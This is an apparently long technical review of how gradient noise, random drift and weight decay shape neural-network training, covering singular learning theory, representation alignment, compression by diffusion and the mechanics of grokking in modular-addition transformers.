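Ratzon and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from rodents. They examined four data sets from different laboratories, all recorded in CA1, a part of the hippocampus where many cells respond to the animal's location. Over periods ranging from 200 minutes to 11 days, fewer cells were active or responded to place, and the remaining ones carried more spatial information. Three of the experiments began in an environment new to the animals, and the fourth began after only brief familiarisation. In another data set, these statistics remained stable, which they attribute to longer familiarisation.

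The recordings fit the account, but they can't show that noise caused the trend. Ratzon and colleagues switched off the noise in the network, which no one could do in the animals' brains. A brain that reduced unnecessary activity to save energy would probably show the same trend.

### Do separate networks end up alike?

Networks trained separately on similar data often develop similar internal representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that this is a general tendency. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) attributes this tendency to "entropic forces", its name for the push that the entropic loss predicts.

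Their theorem concerns two deep linear networks that learn the same linear relationship from labels with random errors. The networks may differ in depth and width, and each may receive inputs altered by a different invertible transformation. If both reach the global minimum of the entropic loss, every hidden layer of one is a rotated and rescaled copy of every hidden layer of the other.

The ordinary loss doesn't require this, because one layer can stretch a representation in any way the next layer can undo. Noise removes this freedom, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' identity networks. Two such networks trained with the same label errors end up with the same stretches, so their representations of any two inputs have the same lengths and the same angle between them, even if one network's whole representation is rotated relative to the other's.

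Ziyin and colleagues' theorem describes the lowest point of the entropic loss as the learning rate approaches zero, but doesn't prove that SGD gets there. Arditi and colleagues' theory, which also relied on the entropic loss, failed when the inputs had unequal variances in directions that didn't line up with the label noise. Ziyin and colleagues' theorem covers such data, so there is reason to doubt that SGD always reaches the state it describes.

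The theorem also assumes no weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues show that if weight decay rather than noise selects the solution, the hidden layers depend on each network's own distortions and no longer match. In their experiments with two-layer networks, alignment disappeared under strong weight decay. The theorem is therefore a doubtful explanation for similarities between models trained with substantial weight decay.

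In the clearest demonstration, two six-layer networks learned to classify handwritten digits, and one of them received the images only after a random linear transformation. Every pair of layers became almost perfectly aligned, in both linear and nonlinear networks. But the experiment used Adam, which adjusts the learning rate separately for each weight, while the theorem assumes one rate for all weights.

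The timing also fits poorly with a slow push. The networks trained for five passes through the 60,000 digits at a learning rate of 0.0001, which takes only 300,000 steps even with a batch size of 1. At that learning rate, moving along a minimum-loss set should take on the order of 100 million steps with either Adam or SGD. This estimate ignores constant factors, which could be large, but it suggests that much of the alignment arose while the networks were still learning the task.

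In the two-layer experiments, alignment didn't depend on the batch size. Ziyin and colleagues had predicted this, since without a competing force, weaker noise should produce the same alignment, only more slowly. But a cause unrelated to minibatch noise would give the same result. Ziyin and colleagues also found positive but imperfect alignment between vision transformers of different sizes. These models were downloaded pretrained, so they couldn't vary the noise or the weight decay.

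If the theory is right, noise can greatly change what an investigator finds inside a network. This is still reorganisation, because all the solutions in the theorem compute the same function and noise selects one arrangement of it over the others.

### Does noise only prune?

Most of these results are consistent with the view that noise only prunes what the gradient has built. Dead neurons, merged neurons and silent units all fit this view, as does Wang and Jacot's result that SGD noise can lower a linear network's rank but not raise it. Alignment fits less well because it neither adds nor removes anything. Cases where removing one thing allows another to grow fit even less well.

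Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. In the lazy regime, a very wide network fits its data while each weight hardly moves, so its features stay close to their random starting values. In the rich regime, the features change substantially and adapt to the task. Zhang and colleagues asked whether label noise could move a network from the lazy regime to the rich one.

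In their two-layer linear network, each hidden neuron has a vector of incoming weights w, with a length of about 1 at the start, and a much smaller outgoing weight a. The quantity ‖w‖² − a² plays the same role as D in the two-weight network. If the prediction for input x is off by g, one training step changes this quantity by

η²g²(a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²).

Since a is small, the change is almost always negative. Label noise keeps the error g from disappearing, so the incoming weights shrink. Like the noise-driven push, the shrinking takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η² at a fixed network width.

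To identify the cause, Zhang and colleagues analysed a simplified process in which each outgoing weight jumps at random between three small values while the incoming weights follow the gradient without label noise. The jumps alone shrink the incoming weights. With 100 neurons and a learning rate of 0.0001, their average squared length falls from about 1 to at most 0.01 within 100 million steps.

Once all the weights are tiny, the network is close to the saddle at the origin, where Saxe and colleagues' modes begin to grow. Zhang and colleagues analyse the rest of training as plain gradient descent. The neurons turn towards the direction of the correct solution and then grow until the network fits the data. In this account, the gradient builds the learned features after noise has erased the random ones. It does not build them on a minimum-loss set. If the 100 neurons have weights of size 0.01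 or less, the coefficients of the whole network form a vector of length 0.01 at most, so the network has usually lost its fit to the data.

The proof doesn't fully connect these stages. For actual label noise, it shows only that each neuron moves further from its starting point than the lazy regime allows. In a network with 10,000 neurons, that means moving by just over 0.01. The analysis of the second stage assumes that the weights have already become tiny.

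Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence. They trained WideResNets, a type of image classifier, on 64 photographs. Without label noise, the loss followed nearly the same curve as in a simplified model whose features can't change. With label noise, the loss departed from that curve and the first layer's weights shrank. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or momentum. Label noise raised its test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and the network kept more of its accuracy when they deleted a given share of its weights. None of these measurements identifies the features the networks learned.

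Noise may not be necessary for this transition. The WideResNets also left the lazy regime under sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. That experiment had no label noise, and it had no minibatch noise because it used all the data at every step.

In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that noise can determine whether a network learns a useful feature at all. One part of each input contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the correct label, and the other contains random values that differ between examples. The network can fit its training data by learning the pattern or by memorising the random values.

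Huang and colleagues study cases with a low signal-to-noise ratio, where the pattern is weak compared with the random values. With n training examples, the network memorises the examples faster than it learns the pattern by a factor of roughly 1/(n × ratio²), which is about eleven for 100 examples and a ratio of 0.03. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network therefore memorises the examples first. Once its errors on them are small, the gradient that would have strengthened the pattern is small too. The training loss can become arbitrarily low, but the network still misclassifies at least 24 per cent of new examples.

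Randomly flipping a small fraction of the labels at every step stops memorisation from growing beyond a fixed level. The errors stay large, so the gradient keeps strengthening the pattern until the network classifies almost all new examples correctly. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on photographs with noise added to their fine detail. Label noise improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew with the strength of the image noise.

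With label noise, the network gains a computation it would otherwise lack, so "pruning" is a poor description of the noise's effect here. But the gradient strengthens the pattern, in a number of steps proportional to 1/η, the speed of ordinary learning. The training loss also never becomes small, so the network doesn't reach a set of minima along which it could drift.

The diagonal network with three inputs is harder to explain as pruning. Its third coefficient grows from almost nothing to 1 while the loss, apart from jitter, stays at its minimum. The network starts to rely on an input it had barely used, which is a small example of a new computation. This requires both noise and the gradient, because the gradient is zero until noise disturbs the fit, and then favours the input that helps with both examples. But the third coefficient has to start above zero, and it depends on only two weights.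 None of these studies shows the push building a whole circuit at constant loss.

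## Do random walks settle in simpler regions because they are larger?

The volume argument is another argument for why random motion should favour simple networks. It depends only on the size of regions in weight space, unlike the noise-driven push, which requires curvature or gradient noise to differ from place to place. If simple solutions take up more of weight space than complicated ones, a random walk that moves everywhere with equal ease will spend most of its time among the simple ones. This is the main reason to think that even undirected drift could organise a network.

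The forum essay *My impression of singular learning theory* uses a counting argument to explain why simple functions should take up more room. Suppose a network's weights amount to 20 binary digits. If a simple function requires only 6 of them to be fixed, the other 14 can take any value, so 16,384 weight settings compute it. A function that requires 10 fixed digits has 1,024 settings. A walker equally likely to be at any setting would compute the simpler function 16 times as often. A commenter on the essay notes that this idea goes back to the 1990s.

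The set of solutions can be pictured as a large region with many thin branches. Gradient descent from a random start usually ends in a branch. A long random walk then moves into the large region and almost never reaches the tip of a branch again. This happens only if the walk lasts long enough, no barrier blocks the way, and the noise is equally strong everywhere, which is not true of minibatch noise.

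### Measuring the room around a minimum

In the two-weight network, area can concentrate around particular points. If the target is always zero instead of x, the loss becomes (θ₁θ₂)², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two weights. The minimum-loss set then changes from a hyperbola to the two axes, which cross at the origin. Mathematicians call a point singular if the set crosses itself or comes to a cusp there.

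Consider the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1, which has an area of 4. The loss is below 0.0001 wherever the product θ₁θ₂ lies between −a and a, with a = 0.01. This region has an area of

4a(1 + ln(1/a)) ≈ 0.22.

The loss θ₁² has only one line of minima, and the region where it is below 0.0001 is a strip with an area of 0.04. Two crossing strips would cover about 0.08, so the second line explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from the valleys widening towards the crossing. At θ₂ = 1, θ₁ can move only 0.01 from zero before the loss reaches 0.0001, but at θ₂ = 0.1 it can move 0.1.

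A walker that spent equal time in every part of the low-loss region would spend about 18 per cent of its time in the central square, where both weights are smaller than 0.1, although that square makes up only 1 per cent of the total area. If the loss had to stay below 0.00000001, the walker would spend 55 per cent of its time there.

All points on the axes compute the same function, which always returns zero, so a walker that settled at the crossing would not have learned anything new. The network would only be less sensitive to errors in its weights. At (0, 1), an error of 0.1 in θ₁ changes the network's coefficient by 0.1, while at the origin an error of 0.1 in both weights changes it by only 0.01.

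Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures this room with a number λ, the local learning coefficient. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it through the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume becomes proportional to

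ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where m is a second number called the multiplicity. A lower λ means that more room remains as ε shrinks.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who studies the theory at the University of Melbourne, explains λ by counting the squared terms in the loss. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squared weights, λ is 5. If only eight of the ten weights appear in the sum, λ is 4. For minima like these, λ is half the number of effective parameters as Bushnaq and colleagues count them. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼ to λ instead of ½.

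On the cross, λ is ½ everywhere. The origin differs only in m, which is 2 there and 1 elsewhere. The higher m produces the logarithm in the area formula. The volume difference at a simple crossing is therefore much smaller than the difference between regions with different values of λ.

Volume matters directly in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't move through weight space. It assigns a probability to every weight setting and revises these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, the negative logarithm of a region's probability is roughly

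n × loss + λ ln n,

apart from smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions. If two regions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by 1, the learner favours the roomier one by a factor of about n, or 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples. If their losses differ, the first term eventually decides, because n grows much faster than ln n.

### Can a crossing trap a random walk?

A hypothesis from an online forum applies this reasoning to SGD. Late in training, another minibatch hardly improves the network, so the random choice of examples just moves the weights randomly among equally good solutions, like Brownian motion. The hypothesis is that the weights get stuck near singular points, and that this is why networks generalise well.

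In the simplest example, a walker moves at random around two loops that share one point. The shared point has four neighbours and every other point has two, so the walker visits it twice as often as any other. If each loop has 100 points, the walker spends 1 per cent of its time there, and with 1,000 points it spends 0.1 per cent. This share approaches zero as the steps become finer, so a walk confined to the loops can't spend most of its time at the shared point.

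A more realistic version lets the walker bounce around in the valleys beside the lines. In one such simulation, the walker spent more time near the crossing than the standard formula from physics predicts. This is puzzling because Brownian motion with equally strong noise everywhere should follow that formula in the long run. The simulation's finite steps may explain the difference.

The proponent of this hypothesis described it as hand-waving that nobody should take too seriously as a model of SGD, and recommended counting the weight settings at each level of loss instead. The proponent also conceded that calling the random motion a search for generalisation was an exaggeration, since this would be true only if points near singularities generalised better. In the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory*, a commenter accepted that SGD might favour broad basins but saw no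 mechanism that would draw it to the crossings between them.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tested the idea by running SGD on loss landscapes with one or two weights. In one two-weight landscape, the minima formed a line, and the loss rose quadratically on either side of it except at one point, which was flatter. The runs zigzagged along the line and converged towards that point, as a Bayesian learner would.

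In a second landscape, the line had no curvature in any direction. The runs got stuck as they approached it, and their distance from the flattest point stayed constant even though no barrier blocked them. The Bayesian probability kept concentrating around the flattest point as the number of examples grew, but the SGD runs stayed spread out along the line.

The cross shows why the two outcomes differ. Suppose the targets are random errors around zero and the weights are at (0, 1). Each label error moves θ₁ away from zero, and the noise-driven push then carries the weights to the crossing, just as it carried them to the balanced point on the hyperbola. This push doesn't depend on how much area surrounds the crossing.

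Now suppose the network computes θ₁²θ₂x instead. On the line θ₁ = 0, the gradients on both weights are zero for every example, whatever its label error. No minibatch can therefore move the weights along the line, however much volume there is near the origin.

For models of this type, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows that the strength of gradient noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature in each direction, as Ignashin and colleagues also observed. The volume argument requires a random walk that moves freely in the regions with the most volume, but SGD moves least there. The weights can get stuck at singular points, much as they do in the invariant sets of stochastic collapse, but they can also get stuck in other flat regions that do not have the most volume.

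The experiments with a single weight had a similar outcome. With a large enough learning rate, SGD escaped from a sharp valley into a flatter one, and the first valley's sharpness affected escape more than the height of the barrier did. When both valleys had zero curvature at the bottom, no run escaped from the less flat one. Large networks may behave differently because they have many more directions of escape.

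### Where SGD and Bayesian learning part ways

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared SGD with Bayesian learning in a small network with recognisable features. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. Each input's weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents all six inputs when the polygon is a hexagon, but only five when it is a pentagon.

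The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three weights that were free in the pentagon. A Bayesian learner should therefore favor the pentagon, which has the larger region, when it has few examples, and the more accurate hexagon when it has many. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples, and Chen, Lau and colleagues found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the Bayesian distribution.

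They also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-cornered arrangement. The loss levelled off near the same kinds of arrangements that appear in the Bayesian analysis. Each time the loss dropped to a new plateau, the estimated λ rose, which means that SGD moved to solutions that occupy less volume. Volume alone would favour the opposite direction, but each move lowered the loss. The features formed during these drops.

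The switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared under SGD. Chen, Lau and colleagues suggest that a barrier or a long distance may separate the two solutions, or that the switch may be too rare to see. They conclude that a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training, though they conjecture that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart.

There may be a further reason in some versions of the pentagon. If the ignored input's arrow is short enough and its output's bias is clearly negative, the ReLUs switch off every output that depends on the arrow. The arrow's weights then get no gradient from any example, so minibatch noise can't move them. A Bayesian sampler can still explore these settings because it has its own source of randomness. Any drift that built a sixth feature in this network would have to start from a flat region like this one, where SGD can't drift.

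Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar stages in two transformers: a language model with about 3 million weights and a model with about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression from examples in its input. They estimated λ at many points in training by starting a noisy sampling process from the current weights and pulling it back whenever it moved too far from them. The more easily the process found low losses, the lower the estimate. The random walk was therefore part of the measurement, and training itself need not have resembled one.

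Plateaus in the estimate of λ divided the language model's training into stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which words or pieces of words tend to follow each other. It then learned common longer phrases. Between 6,500 and 17,000 steps, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The attention heads in this circuit began to share information channels before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it.

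Some parts of training also made the models simpler by this measure. The language model's λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while parts of the induction circuit were forming. The regression model's λ fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. During this period, the regression model was still improving on typical inputs and getting worse on unusually large ones. Its loss therefore wasn't constant, so the fall in λ isn't clear evidence of a random walk into a larger region.

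Hoogland and colleagues note that a Bayesian learner would assign more probability to a region with lower λ at the same loss, but they regard a full explanation of these stages as an open problem. They also leave open whether changes in λ cause changes in structure. A new circuit can change the volume of low-loss weights nearby, so finding both changes together doesn't show that the volume caused the circuit to form.

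Later work has not established that results about Bayesian learning carry over to SGD. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian learning, and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the Bayesian posterior. They still consider the theory a useful guide to how structure develops. On AXRP, Murfet similarly treated the step from Bayesian learning to SGD as a prediction to test, because no rigorous argument justifies it.

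### A network that does sample its solutions

The volume argument is on firmer ground if the experimenter supplies the right kind of noise. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, studied very wide networks under Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with noise of equal strength added to every weight. They minimised the cost

E = ½ Σ(output − target)² + (T/2σ²)‖θ‖²,

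where θ stands for all the weights. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise. The second term is weight decay, and σ is the typical size that weights would reach under noise and weight decay alone. Training starts from random weights of typical size σ₀.

When T is small, training has two phases. In the gradient-driven phase, the network quickly fits its data and the noise hardly matters. In the diffusive phase, the weights move slowly through the set of solutions for a time on the order of σ²/T. With σ = 1 and T = 0.001, the diffusive phase lasts about a thousand units of time, compared with roughly one for the gradient-driven phase.

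At the end of the diffusive phase, the probability of each weight setting is proportional to exp(−E/T), which is also the distribution a Bayesian learner would reach. Among solutions that fit equally well, the network is more likely to have small weights, and otherwise it visits regions in proportion to their volume. The volume argument assumes this kind of sampling. Ordinary SGD probably does not get this far, since the networks of Yang and colleagues stopped moving between valleys at about the time they fitted their training images.

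Even complete sampling didn't always improve accuracy. Avidan and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the average prediction on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. With S-shaped activation functions, a small σ₀ and a large σ, accuracy was 10 per cent better after the diffusive phase than before it. With a large σ₀ and a small σ, it was 12 per cent better before diffusion. Units with small weights behave almost linearly, which limits what the network can represent. Diffusion helped when it made the weights larger and hurt when weight decay shrank them. In these cases, accuracy depended on the size of the weights and not on a general advantage of larger regions.

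A weak loss gradient also remains in the diffusive phase. It is comparable in strength to the noise and the weight decay, and it keeps realigning the output weights with the hidden layers as both change. Without this realignment, drift can destroy what a network has learned. When Avidan and colleagues froze the output weights and let the hidden weights drift without a training signal, the accuracy of a network trained to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s eventually fell to chance. A network with ReLU units can retain some accuracy if the classes differ in the overall strength of their inputs, as images of 0 and 1 do.

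The theory can't settle whether diffusion builds features, because features hardly change in such wide networks. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to this theory, explains that in the limit of infinite width, the hidden representations don't depend on the training targets at all. In networks of large but finite width, Avidan and colleagues do find a small learned component that reflects the targets. The neurons that carry it change over time, but this only reorganises something the network has already learned.

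### The dispute over compression by diffusion

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) made an earlier and bolder claim, which popularized the idea of a fast phase of learning followed by a slow random one. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network carried about its input and about the correct answer. They used the information bottleneck, a theory in which an ideal representation keeps only the details of the input that help predict the answer.

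Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided training into a "drift" phase and a "diffusion" phase. Their "drift" was motion directed by the gradient, unlike the random drift discussed in this report, and it rapidly reduced the training error. During diffusion, random differences between minibatches dominated the updates, and the layers slowly lost information about the input. They called this "compression by diffusion" and thought it could explain the success of deep learning. Their reasoning resembled the volume argument. A random walk limited only by the training error should move towards the most common weight settings, and these should preserve few irrelevant details.

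If this were right, undirected motion would turn a network that merely fits its data into one with efficient internal representations. But the evidence for larger problems was indirect. For MNIST, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that noise came to dominate the gradient updates, and they took this to be enough for compression to follow. Shwartz-Ziv repeated the two-phase account in his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

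Andrew Saxe and several co-authors challenged the claim in 2018. They trained networks on the full gradient, which removes minibatch noise, and compression still appeared. They found that compression depended mainly on the activation function. It appeared with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, but generally not with ReLU units.

Growing weights can produce this effect. Suppose two inputs give a tanh unit the values 0.5 and 1, so its outputs are about 0.46 and 0.76. If the incoming weights grow fivefold, the outputs become about 0.987 and 0.9999. Someone who measures information by sorting outputs into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 would see the two inputs move from different bins into the same one. The measured information falls because the unit has saturated, and ordinary gradient descent can cause that by enlarging the weights.

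The full-gradient control shows that this kind of compression doesn't require minibatch noise, so compression late in training is not evidence of a random walk. Noise can still affect representations, as it did in Ratzon and colleagues' navigation network, where it made activity sparser. The control also doesn't show what happened during the later phase in the original networks. Their weights may still have been descending a shallow slope, and the full gradient would move them down the same slope without noise.

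## Is grokking a case of drift that builds a circuit?

In grokking, a network fits its training data, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then starts to get new examples right. The training loss is near its minimum for most of that period, so grokking is the hardest case for the view that nothing new forms once the loss stops falling. Power and co-authors first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

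Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* (2022), an essay its author calls mostly speculative, attributes the delay in grokking to undirected drift. Training first brings the weights to a fairly arbitrary point on the set of zero-loss solutions, where the network has probably just memorised its examples. Gradient noise then moves the weights on a random walk across the set until, perhaps much later, they reach a region where the network generalises. Weight decay shortens the walk by ruling out solutions with large weights. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) also models grokking as Brownian motion.

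Networks that have grokked rarely go back, although a random walk that enters a region by chance should eventually leave it too. In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge conceded that the first essay had not explained this and offered two reasons. The first was that noise pushes the weights towards low curvature, which is not undirected drift. The second was that low-curvature regions have more volume. In both cases, noise still has to move the weights.

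### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a grokked network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, for training and the rest for testing.

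The trained network treats numbers as positions on a clock face. Its first layer turns the number a into an angle wa, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the hand goes round as a runs through all 113 values. The attention heads and the next layer then add the two angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

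and a matching one for the sine. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right one. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks trained from four other random starts used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

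Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. This meets the first half of the standard for a new computation, but the second half requires showing that the network did not have the circuit earlier.

### When the circuit forms

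A circuit can grow unnoticed while a memorised solution still produces the answers, so Nanda and colleagues tracked two other losses during training. The excluded loss is the training loss after deleting the five frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on them. The restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain, so it falls as the circuit gets better at doing the task alone.

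In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was not yet using the circuit. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the training and test losses both stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually shifting its training answers from memory to the circuit. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The sudden improvement known as grokking therefore came after the circuit had formed. The circuit grew steadily, like the hidden progress in sparse parity, and Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence that the network did not find the solution by chance.

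Each training step used the gradient computed on all the training data, so there was no gradient noise. Without that noise, neither a random walk driven by minibatches nor the noise-driven push can explain this circuit.

Weight decay, on the other hand, was strong. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, it removed 0.1 per cent of every weight at each step. Over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, this would have shrunk a weight that the gradient did not maintain to 0.03 per cent of its starting size. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout this phase, and faster during clean-up. When they switched weight decay off, the network still memorised, but the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form.

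The delay in generalising also depends on training repeatedly on limited data. Networks that saw at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised immediately, and they too learned to add angles, so ordinary descent can build this circuit without a plateau. With fewer pairs, memorising lowers the loss more quickly, and the circuit has to replace a solution that already fits the training data. In a related task, adding five-digit numbers, a network that received fresh examples at every step showed no grokking, and its training and test losses fell together.

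### Shrinking the weights without losing the fit

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and co-authors' explanation of why shrinking the weights would produce a trigonometric circuit. In their account, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever achieves the same fit with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with each additional example, but the general rule does not. Nanda and colleagues' results with a smaller modulus agree with this. Modulo 53 there are only about 840 training pairs, so memorising them needs relatively small weights. Networks trained with the original weight decay never generalised, but networks trained with five times as much did.

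The competition explains which solution wins but not the path the weights take to it. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derive the path for training with very small steps, which follows

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss and λ the strength of weight decay. If λ is tiny, the first term dominates at the start and brings the weights to a set of minima. Weight decay then keeps pulling them towards zero. The part of this pull that points off the set meets resistance from the loss gradient, but nothing opposes the part that points along it. The weights therefore slide along the set in whichever direction shrinks them fastest, over a time proportional to 1/λ. Musat's *The Geometry of Grokking* proves a very similar result for networks with squared error.

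Musat illustrates it with a network of three weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the training loss is zero wherever the weights add up to 3. Suppose the first phase ends at (3, 0, 0). The network fits its example, but it has learned to triple the first number, so it returns 6 for 2 + 5 + 1. The direction that shortens the weights fastest while keeping their sum at 3 leads straight to (1, 1, 1). Along this path, their squared length falls from 9 to 4.5 at the halfway point, (2, ½, ½), and then to 3, the smallest value possible for that sum. At (1, 1, 1), the network adds any three numbers correctly and returns 8 for 2 + 5 + 1.

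The training loss hardly changes as the weights move toward (1, 1, 1). With λ = 0.01 in Musat's version of the loss, (sum − 3)² + λ‖w‖², weight decay holds the sum of the weights at about 2.99, and the squared error stays at 0.0001 along the whole path. An error in the sum halves in about 0.1 units of time, while the distance to (1, 1, 1) takes about 35 units to halve.

Gradient noise could not have caused this. The gradient of the single example always changes all three weights equally, so even label noise would leave the differences between them fixed. Without weight decay, the network would keep tripling the first number no matter how long it trained.

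The adder also shows that whether the motion helps depends on the task. If the true rule had been "triple the first number", (3, 0, 0) would have been the right answer, and the same motion would have led away from it. Boursier and colleagues say that their theorem concerns only the path of the weights and doesn't by itself imply better performance on new data. To connect the two, they rely on the frequent observation that networks with smaller weights generalise better.

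A second example comes from slides published by Microsoft (2024), in which a model has to complete a table from five known entries:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | 3 |
| ? | ? | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | ? |

Early in training, the model fills the missing entries with zeros. Later it finds the multiplication pattern, with rows 1 2 3, 2 4 6 and 3 6 9. Both tables fit the known entries, but the sum of the singular values, which weight decay keeps low in models of this kind, is about 14.2 for the first and 14 for the second. The rank falls from 3 to 1, so the later table is simpler, and its predictions are also right. According to the slides, the switch happens at a time of ln(α)/λ, where α is the scale of the starting weights. Raising α from 10 to 100 would therefore double the wait. Consistent with this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who could induce or eliminate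 grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights.

Three equal weights and a table of rank 1 are both much simpler than a circuit. Musat's experiments on modular addition come closer to one. In small two-layer networks, the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely while the networks were grokking. Musat also derived an equation for the first layer alone by assuming that the second layer adapts to it quickly. Simulating training with that equation reproduced both the delay and the circular arrangement of numbers that the clock-face method depends on.

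Movement at almost constant training loss can thus produce a computation that the network did not have before. But this movement is closer to slow descent on the weight penalty than to undirected drift, because it has a preferred destination and the equations contain no random term. In the adder, the penalty falls from about 0.09 to 0.03 while the training loss stays almost constant. The type of penalty also matters, because when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, none of their runs grokked at any of the three strengths they tried. They suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the clock-face method requires it to be spread out.

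The theories apply only loosely to Nanda and colleagues' network. They assume plain gradient descent with vanishingly small weight decay, whereas that network was trained with a version of Adam and weight decay strong enough to erase any unused weight. Boursier and colleagues also exclude classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because without weight decay the weights of such a network grow without bound and never converge to a set of minima.

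### What makes the new weights grow?

Weight decay can only shrink a weight, but w₂ and w₃ in the adder grow from 0 to 1. They grow because of the small loss gradient that remains. At (3, 0, 0), weight decay lowers w₁ at a rate of 6λ and does not change the two zero weights. The sum falls slightly short of 3, so the gradient raises all three weights at a rate of 2λ each. Overall, w₁ changes at a rate of −4λ, and w₂ and w₃ each change at +2λ.

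Musat correctly concludes that the loss gradient causes no movement along the zero-loss set, because raising all three weights equally moves them perpendicular to the set. Yet all the growth in w₂ and w₃ comes from the gradient. Similarly, in the diagonal network with three inputs, label noise shrank all the coefficients and the gradient restored the most useful one fastest.

The clock-face circuit must have grown this way too, since weight decay was shrinking its weights all along. The gradient had not vanished either, because Nanda and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, a loss that a network can still lower after it gets every training example right.

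Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, base their theory of the delay on this leftover gradient. They start from the premise that if a position that matters receives almost no attention, later layers with weights of limited size cannot recover the information there. A transformer must therefore learn where to attend before it can generalise.

In their account, the layers after attention first memorise the training data, using whatever the attention heads pass on. The gradient that would correct the attention then becomes very small, because its upper limit is proportional to the square root of the loss. If the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights of the memorising layers until they can no longer hold all the examples. The loss then rises slightly, the gradient on the attention grows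 again, and the heads shift their attention to the right positions.

The wait lasts about

(2/λ) ln(size of the weights after memorising / largest size that still generalises),

where λ is now the fraction of the squared weights lost per step. With λ = 0.002 and weights that have to halve, this gives about 700 steps. Hidajat and colleagues call the formula a lower bound, but their assumption about the optimiser only limits how slowly the weights can shrink, so it is better to treat it as an estimate.

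Their experiments used addition modulo 113. The gradient on the attention fell by orders of magnitude after memorisation, and test accuracy rose only after attention had nearly reached the right positions. Adding a penalty that pulled attention towards those positions made grokking happen earlier, roughly in proportion to the penalty's strength. Further runs fixed the size of the later layers and the attention pattern separately. With the right size but attention forced onto irrelevant positions, accuracy stayed at chance, which was certain in advance because such a network has no access to the numbers it has to add. The more informative case had the right attention but no control on size, and the network improved without generalising fully.

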